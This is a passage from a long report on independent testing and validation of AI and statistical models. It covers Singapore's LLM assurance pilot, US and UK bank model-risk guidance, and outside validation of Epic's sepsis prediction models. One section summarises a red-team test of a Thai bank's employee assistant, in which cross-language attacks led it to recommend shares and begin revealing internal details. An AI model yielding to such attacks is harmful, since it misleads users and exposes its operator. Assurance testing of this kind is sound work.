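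In some cases the recommendation was right even though at least one of the facts was wrong, because different findings can lead to the same advice. Suppose that either a large polyp or a high number of polyps calls for an early return visit. An application that misreads a large polyp as small will still give the right advice to a patient who has many others, but the wrong advice to a patient who has only the large one. An assessor who graded only the recommendations would record the first case as a success.

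SoftServe also found that the reasons for some recommendations were unclear, and that extracting the eight facts one at a time appeared considerably more accurate than asking for them all at once. The assessor's script did not cover a few unusual cases. The hospital had to change its instructions to the model slightly so that the scripts could read the output, so SoftServe tested a somewhat different version from the original. Neither the hospital nor SoftServe has published the scores. They concluded that 100 reports could not represent the variety of real ones, and suggested showing the source text beside each fact and sending doubtful cases to a person.

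### Writing the report

An assessor's report should identify the version tested and explain how the assessor chose the cases, how reliable the grading was and what the developer declined to provide. It should include enough detail for a second assessor to repeat the work. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, notes in an account of a joint exercise with Singapore and other partners that small changes in method can have a large effect on the results. The findings also apply only to the version tested. AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)* reports that, during tests of a voice program that trains medical students, fixing one problem occasionally caused another elsewhere. After a developer corrects a fault, the system therefore needs a new test that covers more than the corrected part.

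Singapore chose to publish the testing methods and keep the results private. The pilot's organisers did not ask to see the results. In the pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, only the deployer and the testing firm receive the results unless they agree otherwise, and participants can exclude regulators, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025). Nobody certifies the applications. These terms probably made companies more willing to take part, and lessons from the programme helped IMDA write its voluntary guidelines, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). But the terms also leave outsiders unable to judge most of the applications. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that the programme had supported tests of 30 applications by May 2026, including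 a new group of 13.

AI Verify Foundation's *Jingjai*, one of the later case studies, reports substantial findings from tests of an assistant that answers questions about insurance and financial benefits for employees at the technology arm of KASIKORNBANK, a large Thai bank. Vulcan, an AI security firm, combined 11 threats, 29 methods of attack and four forms of language to make 1,276 test cases. Attacks in Thai succeeded slightly more often than attacks in English. Attacks in Thai written with Latin letters succeeded less often, but only because the assistant did not understand them, so the success rate alone would have made it look safer than it was.

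When asked what to buy, the assistant also named particular shares, although the company wanted it to give facts and no advice. It showed bias against people from rural Thailand and began to reveal details of its internal workings. The case study gives no success rates, so readers cannot tell how large the differences between languages were. The published examples support its recommendation of tighter monitoring and stronger controls, but Vulcan has a commercial interest in that advice because it sells monitoring and protective software.

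### Assessing how people built the system

The assurance method that Kim and colleagues developed starts earlier than any of these tests, with the decision to build a system. The assessor first uses a responsibility matrix, a table that shows how far leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and affected people should be involved at each stage of the system's life. An interview protocol supplies questions for each group. The assessor also collects data, code and documents, and then grades the system using a maturity matrix, which has four levels for each topic, from "lagging" to "industry-leading". Process and outcome are graded separately. For example, a team that never considered how staff currently do the job is lagging in its process for fitting the system into the organisation. The assessor's recommendations are the criteria for the next level up.

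Using a report template, the assessor then gives the whole system one of four grades. The lowest is for inadequate access, and the others range from failing to meet basic expectations to following best practice. Including a grade for inadequate access is a good idea because it prevents a developer that withholds data from receiving a favourable report based only on what it chose to show.

The researchers tried the method on two systems. At a large private company, they interviewed four people about a tool for tagging business documents. The company's leaders had pushed for an AI project despite little evidence that this one was feasible, and the builders had not consulted the intended users enough. One designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". Users responded badly to the tool during testing, and the company never deployed it, though it could have scored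 perfectly on an accuracy test.

The housing-aid tool was still in testing when the interviews took place. Three successive teams had worked on it, and knowledge was lost as people left. One staff member who used the tool wanted to know its later effects but had no way to find out. The same person found some of the questions remote from their own work and doubted that people in need of housing would understand them at all, which is a problem for a method meant to include the people affected.

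Six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance also gave their opinions after a ten-minute presentation. Most thought the method comprehensive and easy to learn. They disagreed about how likely assessors were to make errors with it, and one warned that the errors could be "quite severe". Another repeatedly called the method too general. A lawyer at a car company could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, because insiders often know more than outsiders.

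The two trials are thin evidence that the method works. The researchers tested their own method, and the maturity matrix they applied to the document-tagging tool was based on interviews from that same trial. They found the experts through their own contacts and industry organisations, and PwC, which sells AI assurance, helped fund the research. They did not collect the system's data, performance figures or documentation in either trial. The trials show that interviews can reveal organisational problems, but they leave the grading of outcomes largely untested. They also cannot show that a system with a high grade makes fewer mistakes, or that following the recommendations improves it. To find out, Kim and colleagues propose tracking systems over time and comparing teams that use the method with teams that keep their existing practices.

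## Banking and validation by people who did not build the model

US regulators have expected banks to have models checked by people who did not build them since April 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks had relied on models that underestimated how strongly losses would move together, and too few people had challenged those models.

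Under the arrangement that followed, one team builds a model and a separate validation team tests it, normally before the bank relies on it. Internal audit checks whether the bank has a rigorous process and follows it, usually without repeating the tests. This is banking's version of the "three lines of defense", and all three groups work for the bank.

### Effective challenge

Regulators call the validators' contribution "effective challenge". The 2011 text, which survives as the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2017), defines this as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. If the lending department ignores a validator's report, the validator has not provided effective challenge, however good the report is.

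In its 2011 covering letter, the Federal Reserve said effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. The current terms are expertise, independence and standing, which mean much the same thing.

Expertise means knowing the lending business as well as the statistics. A validator who knew only the statistics might approve a model that treats a decorator's quiet winter as a sign of financial distress. Independence means being detached enough from the model to judge it objectively. The 2011 guidance suggests tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews, since a bank could otherwise reward them for being quick or agreeable. Standing is the authority to have a fault dealt with. A junior validator can have it if she reports to someone the head of lending cannot overrule.

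Banks also hear about faults from the managers who use a model, but the FDIC text warns that these managers are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. A sales manager with a lending target will soon complain about a model that refuses too many applicants, but may never complain about one that approves too many.

### A loan-default model under review

Suppose a bank builds a model that estimates a small-business borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, say 6%, from their income, debts and payment history. The 2011 guidance divides validation into three parts. A validator following it would begin with conceptual soundness, which means checking whether the model's design and data suit its purpose.

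The validator reads the developers' reasons for choosing each input and discovers that they had no reliable income figure for self-employed people, so they used the previous month's bank deposits. The guidance allows a substitute if the developers identify, justify and document it, but this one is hard to justify for a decorator who receives nothing in March and $6,000 in April. She then changes one input at a time. If an extra $50 in deposits moves the estimated risk from 6% to 11%, the model is probably unstable. She also tries extreme values and compares the design with an alternative, such as average deposits over a year.

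The second part, outcomes analysis, compares the model's predictions with what happened. One form, back-testing, uses data from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. Developers normally also set aside some of their original data for testing, but under the guidance this is not a substitute for back-testing. Data from the same years cannot show how well the model predicts when interest rates rise. The table shows invented results for 8,000 loans.

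| Estimated risk of default | Loans | Predicted defaults | Range that chance could explain | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,000 | 40 | 28–52 | 44 |
| 3% | 3,000 | 90 | 72–108 | 99 |
| 8% | 1,000 | 80 | 63–97 | 130 |

The groups with higher estimates defaulted more often, so the model ranks borrowers correctly. Its estimates are also about right for the 7,000 safer loans. In the riskiest group, however, the model predicted 80 defaults and there were 130. A bank that tested only the ranking would miss this and charge those borrowers too little interest to cover its losses. The ranges assume that borrowers default independently. In a recession many default together, so the validator has to work out whether the model or the economy caused the extra defaults.

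Back-testing covers only people who received a loan, so if the bank refused the decorator, her case isn't in the table. The FDIC text mentions credit bureaus as a source of comparison data. Their records might show whether people this bank refused went on to repay other lenders.

The third part, ongoing monitoring, starts when the model goes into use. The bank checks that the incoming data are still accurate and that only approved people can alter the code. It also tracks overrides, cases in which staff reject the model's output. Suppose credit officers approve 200 applicants whom the model would have refused. The model predicts that 24 of them will default, but only five do. That gap is a reason to examine the model, even though the officers presumably chose the most promising applicants. Under the 2011 guidance, a high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improve results, often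 means that a model needs revision.

Validators can also restrict a model's use or stop its use altogether. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank was not to use a model with significant deficiencies, or was to use it only under very tight constraints, until the bank had dealt with them. If the deficiencies were too severe to fix, the bank was to reject the model. Here, the bank might use the model for the two safer groups and have credit officers decide the riskiest applications while the developers correct the model.

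### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC (2026) linked the change to its efforts to reduce unnecessary burden on banks. The new guidance keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation but leaves much more to each bank's judgement.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
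|---|---|---|
| Banks mainly concerned | Banks of any size, in proportion to their use of models (the FDIC left out most banks below $1 billion) | Banks with over $30 billion in assets, and some smaller ones with significant model risk |
| Who validates | Generally people who neither build nor use the model and have no stake in the result | Experts with enough independence to stay objective |
| Review of models in use | At least once a year | Varies with the model and its use |
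| Response to serious faults | Tight limits or no use until fixed, and rejection if the faults are too severe | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "may be warranted" |

In 2011, the agencies wrote that validation "involves a degree of independence from model development and use". In SR 26-2, issued in 2026, they wrote that the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure". The difference is smaller than these quotations suggest, because the 2011 guidance also stated that independence "is not an end in itself" and let developers do some of the validation work. However, it required an independent person to review that work critically and carry out further checks. SR 26-2 has no such requirement, although it mentions conflicts of interest between development and validation groups.

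The agencies are right that a separate department can approve models without much thought. But an examiner can see from an organisation chart whether validators report to the head of lending, while judging a review's rigour requires reading it closely and perhaps repeating part of it. A bank whose developers validate each other's models can now more easily argue that this is good enough.

The new guidance also states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". SR 11-7 was also called guidance, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that it was a rule under the law on congressional review, according to the American Banker article. Under SR 26-2, regulators will still criticize a bank when insufficient risk management is linked to unsafe or unsound practices or to violations of law, according to KPMG's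 *Model risk management revised interagency guidance*. An examiner who learns that nobody validated the loan model therefore needs further grounds for criticism, such as evidence that the bank was taking dangerous losses as a result.

Banks at or below the $30 billion threshold can generally rely on their own internal practices, unless they have many complex models or do business outside traditional community banking. The OCC had already relaxed its position for small banks. Its *Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a 2025 clarification that the agency's guidance did not require community banks to validate models every year.

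A bank may also start using a model before validation is complete. SR 11-7 allowed this when a lack of data or another limitation prevented the necessary checks, provided that the bank reported the gap and added other controls. SR 26-2 gives "an urgent business need" as an example of a good enough reason, and a competitor's product launch might count as one. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the relevant people about them and consider restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. For the loan model, this could mean capping loan size and having a credit officer approve every loan. SR 26-2 sets no deadline for fixing whatever remains, but the consultancy CRA, in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), advises banks to set one and to make such early use infrequent.

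The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists a narrower definition of "model" among the main changes. A model must now be a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories, which excludes fixed rules without such a theory. If the bank automatically refuses anyone who has been in business for less than two years, that rule might need no validation under the guidance, even though it could lead to the decorator being refused, just as a bad score could.

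### Models that the bank cannot see inside

Many banks buy their models, and the seller may keep the code, data or method secret. SR 26-2 still calls for validation of these models, by the bank's own staff or by outsiders. Sound practice includes understanding the model's concept, design, development data and performance, and checking its results once it is in use. CRA writes that banks "must" understand these things, but the agencies describe the guidance as unenforceable, so "must" is too strong.

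A validator can learn a lot about a purchased loan model without seeing its code. She can ask the vendor which kinds of borrower were in the development data and what its own tests found. She can run several thousand of the bank's past applications through the model and compare the estimates with what happened. Changing one input at a time may reveal instability. She can also build a simpler model from the bank's own records and investigate the applicants for whom the two models give different estimates. As with any black-box test, however, she may find errors without finding their cause.

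CRA, which sells help with vendor models, expects large banks to validate these models reasonably well because their experts can guess a vendor's likely approach and build good comparison models. It thinks validation will be difficult for community banks and credit unions, which have little leverage over a major vendor, and suggests that they pool their efforts.

Pooling would also make it easier to tell a model's errors from chance. Suppose a small bank has 900 business loans, and its purchased model predicts 15 defaults in a year. If 20 borrowers default, the difference could easily be chance. But if 40 similar banks use the same model and have 800 defaults in total when it predicted 600, chance is no longer a plausible explanation. A single outside assessor could run the shared test and demand documents that no small bank could obtain alone. Each bank would still need to check the model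 on its own customers, because a model that works on average across 40 banks might work badly in a farming town.

### Generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that plan and carry out several steps autonomously) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore does not cover a language model that reads the decorator's bank statements and drafts a recommendation for the credit officer, or an email-drafting tool like the one Standard Chartered tested in Singapore. It does cover other AI models, such as a loan-default model that uses ordinary machine learning. A bank should still decide on controls for the excluded systems through its general risk management. The boundary is hard to draw because, as CRA observes, agentic systems often contain traditional models.

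The American Banker article accepts that SR 11-7 was a poor fit for language models but objects that the agencies removed it without replacing it. When several agents work in sequence, one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input, and a framework designed for single models does not address this. A second American Banker opinion article, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, defends the exclusion, arguing that the technology is changing too fast for any fixed framework, and adds that existing risk management expectations still apply. Banks still have the least specific guidance for some of the systems that are hardest to test.

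The agencies promised a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In July 2026 CRA still described it as planned, and there was no sign of it by early December. *Agencies Seek Information on Banks' Use of AI, Machine Learning* (ABA Banking Journal, March 2021) reported an earlier request from the agencies about how banks used AI and what governance and controls were appropriate.

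Examiners had begun to raise AI in routine bank examinations by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that by October three top US regulators were asking about advanced models, including whether banks can control increasingly autonomous systems.

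On 4 November 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for such questions in a bulletin titled *Super Intelligence*, the agency's current term for AI. The OCC (2026) suggests that uses with more serious consequences may need closer human oversight and "more independent validation". A bank may classify risk by what could go wrong and how much authority the technology has, rather than by how sophisticated it is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps to draft internal documents. This is a better way to decide what needs checking than April's definition of a model, which excludes many simple rules however much harm they could do.

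The OCC's framework still leaves banks a lot of freedom. Banks may adjust how independent their checks are to suit each use, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework creates no new regulatory expectations and that banks are not expected to assess themselves against it.

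State regulators have produced their own guide, with questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so the guide could reach many lenders that SR 26-2 largely does not cover.

Officials disagree about whether to loosen or tighten supervision. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours a lighter touch for low-risk uses of AI, according to *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026). State attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, which excluded agentic AI, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, as reported in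 Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

### Other countries' positions

The United Kingdom has kept independence more prominent. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, sets out five principles for managing models in *SS1/23* (2023), and the fourth is "Independent model validation". KPMG's *PRA model risk management principles* (2023) says that validation should continuously challenge both the development and the use of models. Whoever approves a model should also ensure that the bank acts on the validators' recommendations. This gives validators some of the standing that effective challenge requires, because an approver who ignores their findings neglects a specific duty.

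These expectations took effect on 17 May 2024, but the PRA applies them only to firms permitted to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. Small lenders are therefore often outside the main guidance in both countries, for different reasons. In April 2026, the same month US agencies loosened their guidance, the PRA extended SS1/23 to the models these firms use in stress tests. Grant Thornton's *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23* calls this a genuine tightening of standards.

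CRA reports that the United Kingdom and Canada are adding AI to their guidance on model risk, while the United States will probably write a separate standard for generative and agentic AI. Canada defines a model especially broadly, as almost any algorithm that turns data into an output. The two-year rule that might go unvalidated in the United States would probably count as a model in Canada.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, has developed guidance specifically for AI. CRA describes it as based on inventories of AI uses, assessments of how much each use matters, and attention to fairness and explainability. Fairness is a useful addition because a model can predict defaults accurately overall and still treat one group of applicants badly. In 2026, the Financial Stability Board also consulted on sound practices for AI. The Board has no direct power over banks,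 so its recommendations will affect a loan model only if national regulators adopt them.

### An in-house referee or an outside one

A bank's own validators have better access than most outsiders. They can examine code and customer records without negotiating a contract, and they are still at the bank when a model begins to fail months after approval. If the bank gives them the authority, they can also refuse to approve a model, whereas a hired firm can usually only recommend refusal. Visiting assessors seem unlikely to do as well at routine work on hundreds of models.

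Like the bank, in-house validators are also likely to care more about bad loans than about mistaken refusals. SR 26-2 may reinforce this tendency because it defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", while the 2011 definition more explicitly included poor decisions and damage to the bank's reputation. CRA points out that unfair lending can bring legal penalties, which are also a financial consequence. But a mistaken refusal may be lawful, in which case only the applicant bears the loss.

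An outside assessor could examine refusals more closely, but only if the assignment covers them. A firm the bank chooses and pays may adopt the bank's priorities, and it has the same reason to please its client as Gujarat's pollution auditors had. In-house validators depend on the bank even more, since it pays their salaries and decides their promotions.

The best argument that in-house validation can work is that it has always operated under government examiners whom the bank did not choose and cannot dismiss. Under SR 11-7, a validator who wanted to delay a launch could warn the head of lending that an examiner would object to an unvalidated model. That warning is weaker now that departing from the guidance does not by itself bring criticism. Banks with a strong risk culture may carry on as before, but in banks where validators already struggled to be heard, the change probably weakens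 their standing.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how often validation finds serious faults, because banks generally keep validation reports private and US examiners' findings about individual banks are confidential. The agencies based SR 26-2 on fifteen years of supervisory experience and industry feedback, but the document contains no figures on how many models validators had rejected or changed, or how many faults they had missed. Without such figures, outsiders cannot judge whether the stricter expectations of 2011 were worth their cost.

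Counting the faults that validators find would not settle the matter either. If one bank's validators find serious faults in 30 of 100 models and another's find them in three, the second bank might have better developers or less demanding validators. An outside assessor could help show which explanation is right by revalidating a random sample of the same models, as the engineering colleges did with Gujarat's pollution readings. Internal audit does not normally do this, because its role is to evaluate the validation process, not to repeat the validation. Even ten repeat validations a year would, over time, give a bank some idea of what its own team misses.

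## Healthcare and the checks by regulators, certifiers and hospitals

A large bank can build its own loan model and have other employees validate it, but hospitals buy more of their AI. In 2024, 80% of US hospitals with predictive AI used models from their electronic health record supplier, according to ASTP/ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a survey report from the federal office for health technology. Separate organisations therefore share the checks on a clinical tool. The developer studies it, a regulator or certifier may review it, and the hospital can test it on its own patients.

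Sepsis alert software is a typical example. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment lowers the risk of death. The software reads each patient's record every few minutes, calculates a risk score and alerts a nurse or doctor when the score passes a threshold.

### From the developer's study to the ward

The developer collects past records from a few hospitals and decides which patients count as having had sepsis. It trains the model on some of the records and tests it on others, and it pays for all of this work itself. Hospitals might see the results in a journal article, or only in a fact sheet.

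In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. According to the American Hospital Association (AHA), the FDA's rules require tests of safety and efficacy through a premarket submission. The developer carries out the tests. FDA staff judge the results and can ask for more, but they don't normally run the software on patients themselves. Most AI devices take a route called 510(k), in which the developer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The developer pays a fee, and public money covers the rest of the agency's costs. This arrangement avoids the main weakness of Gujarat's old pollution audits, because the fee does not depend on the decision and a developer that expects a harsh review cannot take its application to a rival agency.

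The European Union leaves this job largely to notified bodies, mostly private certifiers that a national authority authorises and monitors. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs a notified body's certificate, while developers of the lowest-risk devices can declare for themselves that they comply. The notified body examines the developer's technical file, clinical evidence and quality system. The developer chooses and pays the body, much as Gujarat's plants chose and paid their auditors. But EU law makes it harder to shop around by barring a developer from applying to two bodies at once for the same assessment, and by requiring it to tell a new body about any earlier application that it withdrew or that another body refused.

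| Check | Who produces the evidence | Who judges it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's study | The developer | The developer, and sometimes a journal's reviewers | The developer |
| FDA review | The developer | FDA staff | The developer, through a fee, and taxpayers |
| Notified body's review | The developer | A certifier that the developer chooses | The developer |
| Hospital's local validation | The hospital, from its own patients | The hospital's staff | The hospital |

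A regulator can reject weak evidence, but it usually relies on what the developer supplies. The hospital's test is often the first to use patients the developer did not select.

### Tools that the FDA does not review

Some clinical software never reaches the FDA. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took certain decision-support tools out of the legal definition of a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the law. A tool must meet four conditions to escape review:

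1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single blood result.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

The prescription-renewal program might meet all four if it showed a doctor the clinic's criteria and the patient's latest kidney result and then left the decision to her. A version that renews prescriptions by itself replaces the doctor's judgement, so it would presumably count as a device.

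The FDA relaxed the third condition in January 2026. It had objected to tools that gave a single recommendation instead of several options, but now says it will not enforce the device rules against such a tool if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that critics of the earlier guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had accused the FDA of adding conditions that the law did not contain. Because the FDA has only promised not to enforce the rules, it could reverse this policy without a change in the law.

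Whether the FDA treats software as a device often depends on urgency. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from her weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can go without review. If the same software predicts trouble within the next 24 hours, the FDA treats it as a device. A doctor in a hurry has no time to check the reasoning, and the FDA notes that automation bias increases when a situation calls for urgent action. For the same reason, it lists as a device any software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raises an alarm. The FDA's guidance is not binding. It also names no products, so a hospital needs to ask the vendor or search the agency's public database to find out whether the FDA has cleared its sepsis alert.

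Software can also count as a medical device because its developer discloses too little about it. In one FDA example, a developer trained software on 100,000 cases from ten sites to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The software fails the fourth condition because the developer does not adequately disclose the inputs or show that it kept the training and validation data separate. Developers therefore have a reason to explain their products, since a good explanation can spare them a review. But a doctor reading that explanation between appointments can only check whether a recommendation follows from a guideline. She can't tell how often the model is wrong across 10,000 patients.

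Software for billing or scheduling is not a medical device, and ASTP/ONC found that these were the fastest-growing uses of predictive AI in US hospitals between 2023 and 2024. Even for software that remains a device, the FDA's advice on evidence has become less clear. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the agency withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January 2026. The decision-support guidance that the FDA reissued three weeks later still refers developers to a document with the same title as the withdrawn guidance, on an international regulators' website.

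### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the electronic health record with the largest share of the US hospital market. In 2018 it added a sepsis prediction model to that record, and hundreds of hospitals switched the model on. Epic had developed and validated the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

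The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Epic's fact sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

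*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had the condition.

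The two sets of figures differ partly because Epic and the researchers measured different things. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Hospitals use these codes to claim payment, and the codes give little indication of when a patient fell ill. The Michigan team used clinical signs and left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

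The model also used antibiotics as an input. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the possible reasons for the model's poor results. A doctor who orders antibiotics probably suspects an infection already. If the score rises after her order, the model looks accurate in a study, but she learns nothing new from the alert.

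Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would be appropriate for attending physicians and nurses because it would reduce false positives, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would reduce false positives, but the model would also have missed more than 67% of the sepsis cases. The AUC would not have changed, because it covers every possible threshold.

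Hospitals had adopted the model based on the developer's figures, and three years passed before this outside test was published. The test required only a hospital's own records and people able to analyse them, with no need for secret code or special access.

### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version that combines many small decision trees and lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues, who needed the figure for comparison, cite a video meeting with two Epic employees as its source.

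They then tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had already adjusted it. To compare the sites fairly, they set each site's threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
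| Share of flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each case within the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Share of sepsis cases that begin in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

This time the outside figures matched or exceeded the developer's. The old version, running in the background at the same four sites, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version did better at every site.

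The number of alerts is still a problem. If a nurse needs two minutes to check each one, Michigan's staff would spend 70 minutes checking alerts for every case that the model detects within 12 hours. That time might be well spent, since correct alerts typically came between one and seven hours before clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But the study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

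Its accuracy figures may also be slightly too high. Staff at the four sites could see the alerts, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics. The study used those orders to decide who had a suspected infection, so an alert could increase its own chance of being counted as correct. The researchers found that sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch, which suggests the effect was small.

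By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one, four years after the Michigan study.

Another test of the new version gave very different results depending on how the researchers counted. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied it at three hospitals around Boston while it ran in shadow mode. They first counted by patient. For patients who developed sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for each true one. They then checked, for each hour, whether a high score in the past two hours was followed by sepsis in the next eight. By this method, the AUC was 0.62, with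 24 false alerts for each true one.

The count by patient suits a hospital that puts someone on a watch list once, while the hourly count is closer to the experience of a nurse who gets repeated phone alerts. The hourly figure may be low partly because the Boston hospitals had not adjusted the model to their own patients. On a similar count, the four systems in the larger study had AUCs between 0.75 and 0.85.

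The two studies differ on muting, where an alert silences later ones for the same patient for eight hours. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend it to reduce the burden. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated it, the AUC dropped to 0.53, little better than chance, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that mattered. A hospital that plans to mute alerts should therefore test the model with muting switched on.

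### Why accuracy differs between hospitals

Sepsis is easier to predict in some patients than in others. A person who arrives in the emergency department with an infection caught outside the hospital often has a recognisable illness, whereas someone who develops sepsis in the second week after a transplant already has abnormal results for other reasons. The new version did worst at the two academic referral centres, Michigan and Oregon, where more of the sepsis began after patients had left the emergency department.

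Age has a similar effect. In the Boston hospitals, the AUC was 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.75 for those over 69. A hospital in a retirement town could get far more false alarms than one in a university city using the same software.

Local routines also affect how well the sepsis alert works, and a faster laboratory might improve it more than a better algorithm would. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and without a blood count, so the model had no reliable score for them in time. At Emory, the figure was 10%.

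The share of patients who have sepsis affects how far staff can trust an alert. MetroHealth had the highest AUC of the four, and the model wrongly flagged only 4% of its patients without sepsis, compared with 12% in Oregon. Yet a flagged patient in Oregon was more likely to have sepsis than one at MetroHealth. Oregon had about 640 sepsis cases per 10,000 encounters studied and MetroHealth about 180, so false alarms at MetroHealth outnumbered true ones even at a low false-alarm rate.

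One hospital's settings can therefore be wrong for another. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases at Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have had many more alerts at Michigan's threshold of 14. A developer cannot easily find the right threshold for a hospital without that hospital's data.

### How many hospitals test their models

Among US hospitals with predictive models, the share that had tested all or most of them rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024 for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias, according to ASTP/ONC. Nong and colleagues, whose study Healthcare Dive covered in January 2025, used 2023 answers and found that 61% of such hospitals had tested their models for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias. ASTP/ONC's broader 2024 figures, 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias, include hospitals that had tested only a few of their models, so comparing them with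 the 2023 study would overstate the increase in local testing.

Hospitals vary widely around the averages. The table gives the share of hospitals with predictive AI that had tested all or most of their models in 2024. Critical access hospitals are very small and usually remote.

| | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% |
| Critical access | 59% | 47% |
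| Using the market-leading health record | 80% | 64% |
| Using another health record | 52% | 45% |

Even these figures may overstate how many hospitals evaluate their models. Only about half of the hospitals invited took part, and the person who knew most about the hospital's technology filled in the form. Nobody verified the answers, and a hospital could count a quick look at 50 records as an evaluation. Another 15% did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether anyone had tested them for bias.

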